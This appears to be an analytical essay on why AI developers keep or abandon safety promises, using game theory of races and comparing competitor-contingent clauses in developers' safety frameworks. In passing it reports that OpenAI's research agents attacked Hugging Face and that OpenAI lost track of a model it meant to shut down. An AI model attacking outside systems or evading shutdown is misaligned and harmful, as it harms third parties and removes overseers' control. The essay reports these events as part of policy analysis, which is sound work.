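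Whistleblower rules are meant to let such people speak up without having to leave. In the earlier inequality, V + pS > C, they raise p, the chance that a breach becomes known. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who manage catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger, and it requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. This kind of law matters most at companies such as Meta and xAI, where one person controls the vote and a worried employee has no independent committee to approach.

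Company policies on whistleblowing are uneven. The Future of Life Institute urges Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to set up and publicise whistleblower policies. Meta has one, but its promise of protection can't easily undo the effect of the company's legal action against a former employee.

### Similar pressure, different conduct

Leaders who can ignore investors seem to run less careful companies, which suggests that investor pressure doesn't explain most careless behaviour. Musk and Zuckerberg can both ignore investors, yet their companies have weaker safety records and ratings than Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta for years resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

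Voting control protects a leader from shareholders but not from competitors, so this comparison doesn't remove all incentives. It suggests that control makes a leader's character matter more, for better or worse. Anthropic spreads that control among seven founders, each with one vote on how to use their joint 50.1%, so a change of heart by Dario Amodei alone would do less damage than one by Musk at xAI.

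Leaders' character does not easily explain why four companies with such different people in charge all weakened their pause pledges. Some may have copied others, but it is unlikely that all four sets of leaders lost their resolve independently.

Both patterns make sense if companies must give up more to keep some promises than others. Suppose that V + pS, the combined value of keeping a promise and avoiding punishment, is 9 at one company, 6 at another and 2 at a third. If keeping a promise means giving up something worth 12, all three will break it, and an observer who looked only at that promise would blame incentives. If it means giving up something worth 4, the first two will keep the promise and the third will break it, so an observer would blame the third company's leaders or rules.

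The record roughly fits this pattern. The developers differ most on promises that require little or moderate sacrifice, such as testing a model properly and publishing the results. They look much more alike on the promise to stop while rivals continue, which probably requires the most sacrifice.

Incentives make it harder to explain why Anthropic refused to drop its limits for the Pentagon, since the refusal cost it revenue. Unlike a pause, though, the refusal didn't let rivals build better models, which may be why Anthropic held firm. Its status as a public benefit corporation may also have helped. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this status was arguably a factor in the dispute.

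The release of Claude Mythos is another case where several explanations overlap. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to the model because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay, but also that they "felt they were leading the pack" at the time. A company that thinks it is ahead loses much less by waiting two months, so the episode is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

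### Changes within one company

Comparing a company with its earlier self removes some of these complications. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg were in charge when their companies made their main safety promises and still are, so nobody has seen how a lasting change of leader would affect these companies. But the companies' money, rules and circumstances have changed.

Anthropic has had the same founders throughout. In early 2025 Amodei said its commitments "have held up pretty well", but within about a year Anthropic had narrowed its security standard and dropped its pause pledge. In the same transcript, he also said that Anthropic's models had not yet reached the level at which its policy required much stricter safeguards, so the commitments had held up while they were still fairly easy to keep. The simpler explanation for the later changes is that the commitments became harder to keep,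 though the founders' values may have changed instead.

OpenAI's conduct improved in at least one respect while Sam Altman remained chief executive. Its safety team probably never received the computing power it was promised in 2023, but in September 2026 the company shelved a finished model over safety concerns. In between, the foundation's committee gained explicit power to stop releases, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. There is no public evidence that the committee was involved in shelving the model, and the scandal over the attack might be enough to explain the decision. Altman's character is unlikely to have changed enough to explain it.

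The broken promise on computing power also shows how much can depend on people below a company's top executives. OpenAI made the promise as a company, but in practice it didn't outlast the resignation of the team's two leaders.

xAI's safety rating fell sharply after SpaceX bought the company, but the sale is an unlikely cause, because Musk controlled xAI both before and after.

These cases suggest that incentives are the main reason companies abandon the promises that would hurt their business most, while leaders and company rules explain more of the variation on promises that would hurt it less. This judgement rests on a handful of cases, and one chief executive pausing development alone, despite serious harm to the business, would be good reason to revise it.

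### What remains when people leave

An agreement that relies on trust between leaders weakens over time, even if none of them ever lies. Suppose five companies sign one because their chief executives trust each other, and each executive has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of being replaced in any year. The chance that all five are still in place after three years is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. A successor might be just as reliable, but the other four would have to find that out.

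Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure. Once most of them have gone and their special share has lapsed, its directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody can replace the whole board at once. If the trust's share passes to another holder, the directors will still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. Those provisions constrain directors much less than a trust that can remove them, because the directors themselves decide what the public benefit requires.

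Rules can also fail while everyone who made them is still there. OpenAI's board had full legal authority to fire Altman in 2023, but he returned because staff and investors refused to accept the decision. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 share prospectus, but it had no legal force, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

A company that relies on another's promise therefore needs to know what the promise depends on. It could ask for prompt notice, and the right to reopen the agreement, if the other company replaces its chief executive, dissolves an oversight trust or reduces a safety committee's powers. Complying would take little effort in years without such changes, and a developer that refused would give its partners good reason to wonder whether it expected to make one.

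## When can an agreement between rivals rest on trust?

How much a developer needs to trust its rivals depends largely on what it would lose if they cheated. It needs to be almost certain they will comply if their cheating would leave it permanently behind, but it can take a chance if it could catch up in a few weeks. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can quantify how much trust is needed.

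### Two games that look alike

Suppose several developers have agreed to hold back, and each then decides privately whether to keep to the agreement or race. A trustworthy developer might value the possible results like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Every rival holds back | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

Rival developers are in an assurance game, or stag hunt, when each prefers joint restraint to racing ahead alone, perhaps because it would suffer too if it lost control of its own system. Each developer's worst result is to hold back while another races, because it loses ground and the danger remains. It should therefore hold back if it expects its rivals to, and race otherwise. Universal restraint and universal racing are both stable, since no developer could do better by changing course alone.

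Swapping the 4 and the 3 produces the prisoner's dilemma. Racing now gives each developer a higher payoff whatever its rivals do, so everyone races and gets 2, even though they would all get 3 if they all held back. Trust does not help, because a developer that was certain its rivals would hold back would still race. Something has to change the payoffs first, such as a heavy penalty for cheating.

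In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2006), a review of a book on trust between states, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev observed that analysts usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. The common objection to an AI slowdown, that rivals will press ahead if one company stops, fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. The objection is a reason to give up on promises if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, but a reason to look for better reassurance if they are in an assurance game.

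The leaders who endorsed a slowdown in September 2026 could still be in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer in that game would also urge everyone to slow down, because it gains from its rivals' restraint even if it plans to cheat.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that repeated interaction can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. A developer that breaks a pause in March may gain that month but lose its rivals' restraint for the rest of the year. This works less well if AI improves so fast that a single breach decides the race, because the others have no chance to retaliate.

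### How much trust is enough

Let q be the chance, as one trustworthy developer sees it, that every rival holds back. Assume for now that a trustworthy rival holds back and an untrustworthy one always races. Holding back is then worth 4q on average, since it yields nothing when a rival races, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Holding back pays when

4q ≥ 3q + 2(1 − q),

which simplifies to q ≥ 2/3. The same sum for the prisoner's dilemma gives q ≥ 2, which no probability can reach.

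| Chance that each rival is trustworthy | q | Value of holding back | Value of racing | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 | 3.08 | 2.77 | Yes |
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.385 | 1.54 | 2.38 | No |
| The same four, with cheating caught in time 80% of the time | 0.385 | 2.52 | 2.38 | Yes |

Adding a fourth rival with an even chance of being trustworthy halves q, and the agreement no longer works. Early detection of cheating makes it workable again. Suppose the others have a 0.8 chance of catching a cheat early enough to resume development and end up in a general race, worth 2 to each of them. Holding back while someone else races is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 on average, and the threshold for q falls from 0.67 to 0.29. The threshold falls because the others lose less on average if they are wrong to trust the fourth developer, even though it is no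 more trustworthy than before.

The agreement in the last row holds only narrowly. It would fail again if the others caught cheating less than about 69% of the time, so it depends heavily on how well outsiders can check a developer's claims. But the example keeps the reward for cheating at 3. If detection also turned a cheat's solo lead into a general race, that reward would fall to 2.2 and the threshold to 0.18.

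Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, give the general form of this sum. Let a be the value of joint restraint, b the value of holding back while the other side races, c the value of racing while the other side holds back, and d the value of a general race. In an assurance game, the trust needed is

(d − b) / ((d − b) + (a − c)).

They identify five factors that favour cooperation: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating (a), a small loss when others don't reciprocate (b), a small gain from exploiting others (c), and a bad result for everyone if all defect (d). In the example, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. For instance, fines for cheating would reduce c, while early detection raises b by making the loss smaller.

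Askell and colleagues assume in their model that being first to market brings at least a moderate advantage. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they do not believe but consider a useful worst case. They use "cooperating" to mean maintaining an acceptable investment in safety while competing on everything else, which is less demanding than slowing down.

Each trustworthy developer makes this calculation about its own rivals, and the agreement holds only if all of them get a favourable answer. Suppose there are four developers and everyone agrees on their reputations: A is at 0.8, B at 0.95, and C and D at 0.9. For A, q is 0.77, which is enough. B has to rely on A as well as C and D, so its q is 0.65, just under the threshold, and it races. A can do B's calculation, so it expects B to race and races too, even though both may be entirely trustworthy. A developer therefore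 has to ask whether each rival is trustworthy and whether that rival trusts all the other developers.

Multiplying the chances assumes that rivals decide independently, which they would not do under shared commercial pressure. Suppose three rivals each hold back with probability 0.99 in an ordinary year, but only 0.5 in the one year in five when investors lose patience with the whole industry. Each holds back about 89% of the time, and multiplying gives q = 0.71. The true average is higher, at 0.80, because the rivals tend to fail in the same years. But in a bad year q falls to 0.125, which is too low for restraint even with the detection in the example, so an agreement that had looked sound for several years could suddenly collapse.

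### Signals that a cheat would avoid

States face the same problem with weapons. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how they can solve it and concluded, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They do so with costly signals, acts that are worthwhile for a trustworthy player but not for an untrustworthy one.

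Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version of Kydd's model and test it. Each player knows its own type but only the chance, t, that the other is trustworthy. Trustworthy players have the preferences of an assurance game, and untrustworthy players have those of a prisoner's dilemma. The two players first play for small stakes, see each other's move, and then play for the main stakes. Yoder and Haynes use the model to study how large the first-round stakes should be, as a fraction α of the second-round stakes.

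Trustworthy players get 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting a partner, 0 from mutual conflict and −1 from being exploited. Untrustworthy players get 2 from exploiting a partner and 1 from mutual cooperation, and their other payoffs are the same.

An untrustworthy player that pretends to be cooperative in the first round loses α, whatever its partner does. With probability t, it then exploits a trustworthy partner for 2 in the second round, so pretending leaves it worse off on average if α exceeds 2t. A trustworthy player that cooperates in the first round gains α if its partner is trustworthy and loses α if not, and with probability t it secures 2 in the second round. When t is below one half, cooperating is worthwhile as long as α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t).

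At t = 1/3, the first round must therefore be worth between 67% and 200% of the second. Some suitable size exists however low the trust, which is Kydd's optimistic conclusion, but at t = 0.1 the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. Setting the stakes slightly too high would then scare off honest partners, and setting them too low would let dishonest ones pass as honest.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for small sums of money. As Kydd expected, cooperation was a better sign of trustworthiness when the first-round stakes were higher. Fewer than 60% of cooperative moves came from trustworthy players when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, but nearly 85% did when it was worth twice as much as the second. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

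Cooperation still fell well short of the model's predictions, especially when trust began low. When the initial level of trust, t, was 1/3, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Executives have better advice than students in a laboratory but far more to lose, so it isn't clear whether they would cooperate more often.

The doubtful fourth developer could in principle signal enough trustworthiness to be included in the agreement. At the invented rates used earlier, keeping one expensive promise raises that developer's standing from 0.5 to 0.75, and q only to 0.58. Keeping a second raises its standing to 0.9 and q to 0.69, just enough for the agreement to hold without any detection.

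Keeping a promise builds trust only if a developer determined to race would have broken it. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits for the Pentagon and the pauses after the summer's break-ins are weak signals by that test. Admitting embedded evaluators fits Kydd's condition better, because ongoing outside access is a greater burden on a developer that is secretly cheating than on one with nothing to hide.

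When the White House adviser David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down alone, he was in effect asking for a costly signal. A refusal wouldn't necessarily expose a ploy, as he claimed it would, because in Kydd's model even trustworthy players refuse to go first if the opening stakes are too high. A few weeks' pause on one kind of training would be a fairer test than an open-ended slowdown.

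### When rivals prefer to race

Trust can help only if developers would rather hold back together than race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one early formal model of an AI race, which does not include promises. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

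A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Teams cut their safety to get ahead until none of them can gain by cutting further. Putting μ = 1.5 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
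|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Enmity always raises the risk in this model, and extra teams usually do. The risk falls as μ rises, because a high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims. They mention agreements only briefly, as a way for teams to escape the race once coordination has improved.

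In the earlier model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that limit. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from researchers at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the kind of moratorium the preprint defends.

The players are two states, and each either races towards superintelligence or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure the team bases on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing here really means taking full precautions, since a state that pauses can still win. The model produces four kinds of race:

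- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would cost so much that both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's lead more than catastrophe.
- In Trust, the two states are in an assurance game.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The outcome depends heavily on C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely. Under the paper's formulas, two evenly matched states race if C is below about 1.6, face the Trust game if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause if it is higher. These thresholds assume that the loser gets nothing and that there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A lead can change the game even if C stays the same. At C = 3, evenly matched states are in the Trust game, but if one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both pause, the laggard races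 and the result is Subversion.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a joint pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of the polls were run only once and asked different questions, so they show that concern is widespread but not that it is growing. The new institutes are better evidence that governments were paying more attention, although a government can fund safety research and still want to race.

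In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether the pursuit of profit alone could make two AI companies slow development. In their model, each firm can choose any development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk never falls as the gap widens. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

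The result turns on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the danger of racing from the point where AI and safety are level. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, there are two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | What the two firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5, or (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; permanent joint pacing cannot last |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1, or (1 − g)α | Pacing; constant racing cannot last |

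"Pacing" means advancing at the speed of safety. Below the lower cutoff, either firm would do better by racing forever, whatever the other did, so no amount of trust could sustain a slowdown. Above the upper cutoff, a firm would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did. Trust matters most between the two cutoffs, where both firms prefer pacing but each should race if it expects the other to.

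The firms in that middle range are playing an assurance game even though both are purely selfish. Neither has to value keeping its promise for its own sake, because the prospect of a dangerous race is reason enough to keep it. But if AI is already too far ahead of safety, the leader would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to race on. Developers that put off a slowdown until they are frightened may therefore find one harder to sustain.

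### Does it help to know more about rivals?

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns a competitor is close behind has a reason to take more risk, and a team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals is less able to judge what it would gain by neglecting safety. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends mainly on enmity and μ, as the table shows.

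Fudenberg and Koh appear to reach the opposite conclusion. When they let firms hide new models for a fixed period before releasing them, restraint became harder to sustain, because a firm that cheated could build a lead before its rival noticed. In the middle range, pacing survives only if this lag is short enough. Firms that see more danger in racing can tolerate a longer lag. With the growth and discount rates from one of their examples and a constant hazard, the longest tolerable lag is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

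The two results conflict less than they seem to, because players can do different things with information in each model. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't punish anyone, so news about a rival can only tempt or frighten them. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they learn, so the prospect of discovery deters cheating. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

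Developers that have agreed to slow down benefit most from learning whether a rival has sped up, provided they learn it early enough to act. Without an agreement, detailed news of how close a rival's next model is could do harm. Public releases are a poor source for either kind of information, since OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came from research models it had not released.

### What real developers do that the models leave out

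Developers can break an agreement by accident. Askell and colleagues admit that their model assumes companies decide deliberately whether to cooperate. But a company can lose track of an AI model it meant to shut down, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. If every breach led straight to a general race, an agreement among companies that make such mistakes would not last long. Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness for this reason, though a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to be careful.

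In the models, restraint is also clearly distinct from racing. Real promises are vaguer, as the arguments over Google's "experimental" release and xAI's coding model showed. For example, in 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI would presumably have to judge whether a rival met that description when it had the most to lose by deciding that the rival did.

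Developers also disagree about the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know how far AI has moved ahead of safety and what risk that creates, but in reality Mistral's leaders play down the risks that Anthropic's leaders emphasise. A company that sincerely believes the risk is low may think it is in a prisoner's dilemma, or see no dilemma at all, and race with a clear conscience. Evidence about the risk might change its behaviour more than evidence about its rivals' honesty would.

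Another difference is that a company isn't a single player. Roussel and colleagues note that states' decisions result from internal contests, and the same is true of developers, where investors and staff can overturn a decision by the board or chief executive. Developers also influence how quickly safety advances, which Fudenberg and Koh treat as fixed. If a slowdown moved researchers from building models to making them safe, safety would advance faster, which in their model makes pacing easier to sustain.

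Experiments suggest that people respond to a race less calmly than the theory assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove players to make unsafe choices. In the game they played, unsafe development earns more in every round but adds to the risk that a company will lose everything at the end. Two companies that always play safe have an expected payoff of 59 each. Two that never do have an expected payoff of 68 each before accounting for that risk, so both do better by playing safe once the risk exceeds about 13%.

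*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of the same kind, in which an unsafe step moves a company forward 1.5 units and a safe step moves it 1. Advanced language models adopted more extreme policies in the game than people did. In both experiments, a failure ruins only the company that took the risk, so a laggard can gamble without endangering its rivals. Anyone applying the results to a disaster that would hit every developer has to allow for that difference.

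If companies behave in the same way, one that falls behind will be a weak point in any slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern addresses this by having the leader wait once AI is far enough ahead of safety, while the follower races until it catches up. The leader would therefore have to give up its lead, whereas critics of the September proposals feared that a slowdown would preserve the leading companies' advantage. A leading developer that offered to give up its lead would be sending a costly signal.

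## What does one untrusted developer do to everyone else's restraint?

Anthropic has promised to use some of its lead for safety if it gets far enough ahead, but the promise doesn't apply if even one distrusted rival is close behind. This promise replaced a simpler pledge to pause in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other leading developers also have competitor-contingent clauses, whose force depends on what rivals do, so distrust of one company can loosen the policies of several.

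### How Anthropic's pause pledge became conditional

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outgrew the safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the required safeguards were meant to keep risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic now says it made this commitment regardless of whether other developers would do the same.

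Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations on its own. The two lists differ most for the most dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers models that could help a well-funded team create new biological or chemical weapons as deadly as COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect these models well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to succeed. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse and to advise policymakers on the threat.

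Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, so it gave up the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do.

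The policy now commits Anthropic to delaying development and release in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
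- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

A single close competitor with poor or unknown safeguards releases Anthropic from both commitments, however careful the other developers are. A competitor that is safe but can't prove it has the same effect, so secrecy weakens the commitments as much as carelessness does. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure which situation it is in.

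After readers asked about this, Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. Every company has that freedom, though, and a rival can't base its plans on it.

### Does a conditional promise bind anyone?

The change caused an argument about how firm the old pledge had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the original policy read as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a "massive" change.

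The commenter is right that the two policies work differently, even if Anthropic could escape both. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to rewrite a public document to avoid a pause, and it received a good deal of criticism when it did. Under the new one, it can decide that a rival is too close and continue without changing the policy. Some of the lost pressure may return because Anthropic now has to publish risk reports explaining whether a model's benefits justify its dangers. Outside reviewers of those reports may publish their disagreements.

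A stronger objection is that if two developers each promise to hold back only when the other does, both can race indefinitely without breaking their word. Treaties often solve this by having everyone's obligations begin together, either on a set date or once a minimum number of members have joined.

Anthropic's second commitment is a little better than this, because a competitor can help trigger it by proving that its own models are safe, without waiting for Anthropic to go first. But the commitment applies only if every relevant competitor does the same, so any one of them can block it.

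The developers' public support for a pause has a similar weakness. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that each call would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause.

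### The clauses compared

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to lower its safeguards in one area of risk if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a shorter statement in which OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements but didn't mention these conditions.

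As written, OpenAI's clause is stricter because its safeguards stay in place if OpenAI can't establish what a rival has done, whereas neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies if Anthropic can't establish this.

| Developer | Date of wording | If a close rival is careless | If a close rival's safeguards are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | No commitment to delay | No commitment to delay |
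| OpenAI | April 2025 | May lower safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Safeguards stay |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | May not adopt its own protocols | Unclear |
| Meta | 2025 | Possibly a higher threshold for stopping | Unclear |

OpenAI's requirement that a change must not "meaningfully" increase the risk offers limited protection, because small increases can add up across developers. Suppose the first poorly guarded model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by ten percentage points, and each later one adds one point. Five more developers could each decide that one point isn't meaningful, and together they would add five. The rule about staying ahead of the careless rival on safety sets a minimum standard, but that minimum falls if the rival lowers its own standards.

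OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges if safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a release even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause or announce anything.

Google DeepMind was vaguer in February 2025, saying that whether it adopted the protocols in its own framework might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Meta made a plainer promise, quoted in METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks, that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. But Meta based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On one reading, a model no longer does so once a rival has released something equally dangerous, so each careless release raises the threshold.

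Other developers have avoided that problem by using a baseline from a fixed date, so a rival's later release can't make a new model look harmless by comparison. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with known biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures help with new ones against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, with some companies citing rivals' conduct. Anthropic explains its retreat in its own policy. The changes varied widely in size, though. Anthropic dropped its central commitment, while OpenAI's framework still required safeguards during the development of its most dangerous models.

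OpenAI's clause may not last either. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the whole framework, and the new version could tighten or loosen the clause.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

If careless companies will build dangerous AI anyway, a careful one may do more good by competing with them than by stopping. Anthropic was founded on this idea, and there is a serious case for it. Safety researchers need powerful models to study, and Amodei compares doing safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A leading company can also speak to governments with authority and raise its rivals' standards, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he adds that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defences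 against AI that others build carelessly.

A rough calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose three developers are equally likely to be first to build a system that could cause a catastrophe. The careful one would have a 5% chance of causing it and the others 20% each, which makes the overall risk 15%. If the careful developer quits and nobody else changes, the risk rises to 20%. But if its presence makes the other two hurry, so that their risk grows from 20% to 27.5%, the overall risk is 20% with or without it. Beyond that point, it would do more good by leaving. (The numbers are invented.)

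Amodei has conceded that the second effect exists, but nobody has measured it. His evidence that rivals copied Anthropic's safety practices shows that the first effect also exists, but it doesn't show which effect is larger.

But every company can say the same thing about the others. Each of the three developers might sincerely believe that it is the one with the 5% risk. All three would then stay, and at least two would be wrong. The argument leads developers to the same decision whether or not they are right about themselves, so a developer's willingness to use it is no evidence that the developer is careful.

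A company's actions toward its rivals are better evidence. A developer that races only because others do should want a rule that stops everyone, whereas one that uses its rivals' racing as an excuse would probably resist such a rule. Amodei now wants legislation, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him calling law "the only way to ensure widespread compliance". By contrast, the Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their public policy positions into line with their safety commitments. However, a company risks fairly little by supporting a law that is not yet likely to pass.

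The argument also gives a company a reason to match its rivals, but not to push ahead of them. Amodei says that a company that is behind has less influence over its rivals but still has some. Zvi Mowshowitz uses this against him on his blog thezvi, arguing that a company can encourage better practices from second place or a tie for first, as long as it stays close to the frontier.

Anthropic has recently tested how far it can let competitors gain on it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to UA.News, Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay.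 Twelve days before his announcement, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had also described the company as "pacing" its models.

Anthropic didn't wait for proof that its rivals were safe, so distrust of them doesn't rule out all restraint. The delay is only six weeks, however, and Amodei expects smaller research projects, which are continuing, to make up for some of the lost time. He still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic is unlikely to lose its place at the frontier in six weeks, so the delay is consistent with the view that it must stay there.

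In its 2018 charter, OpenAI offered another way out of the race when it promised to give up its own attempt and assist a "value-aligned" rival that was ahead. It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by this. The promise would fit well with Anthropic's, since a leader could slow down more safely if the runner-up had agreed not to overtake it. But OpenAI would first have to accept Anthropic, which was founded by dissenters from OpenAI, as value-aligned.

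### Agreements that leave someone out

Developers that trust one another could slow down together without the others. This would work for a while if they had a lead, and the length of that lead matters more than how sharply they slow down.

Let L be the members' lead over the best hold-out, in months of normal progress. Members slow to a fraction s of their normal speed, and the hold-out advances at h, measured on the same scale. If h is greater than s, the hold-out catches up after

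L / (h − s) months.

By then the members have gained L(1 − s) / (h − s) months of extra time compared with developing at full speed. If they slow to half speed, the results are as follows:

| Hold-out's speed | Members lead by 3 months | Members lead by 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Level after 3 months, 1.5 gained | Level after 12 months, 6 gained |
| 1.0 | Level after 6 months, 3 gained | Level after 24 months, 12 gained |
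| 0.8 | Level after 10 months, 5 gained | Level after 40 months, 20 gained |
| 0.6 | Level after 30 months, 15 gained | Level after 120 months, 60 gained |
| 0.5 or less | Never level | Never level |

If the hold-out moves at the members' normal speed, the extra time members gain by slowing down equals their original lead, whether they stop completely and use up the lead quickly or slow down gently and use it up slowly. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two to work on safety. A partial agreement could provide that against such a hold-out only if the members began a year or two ahead.

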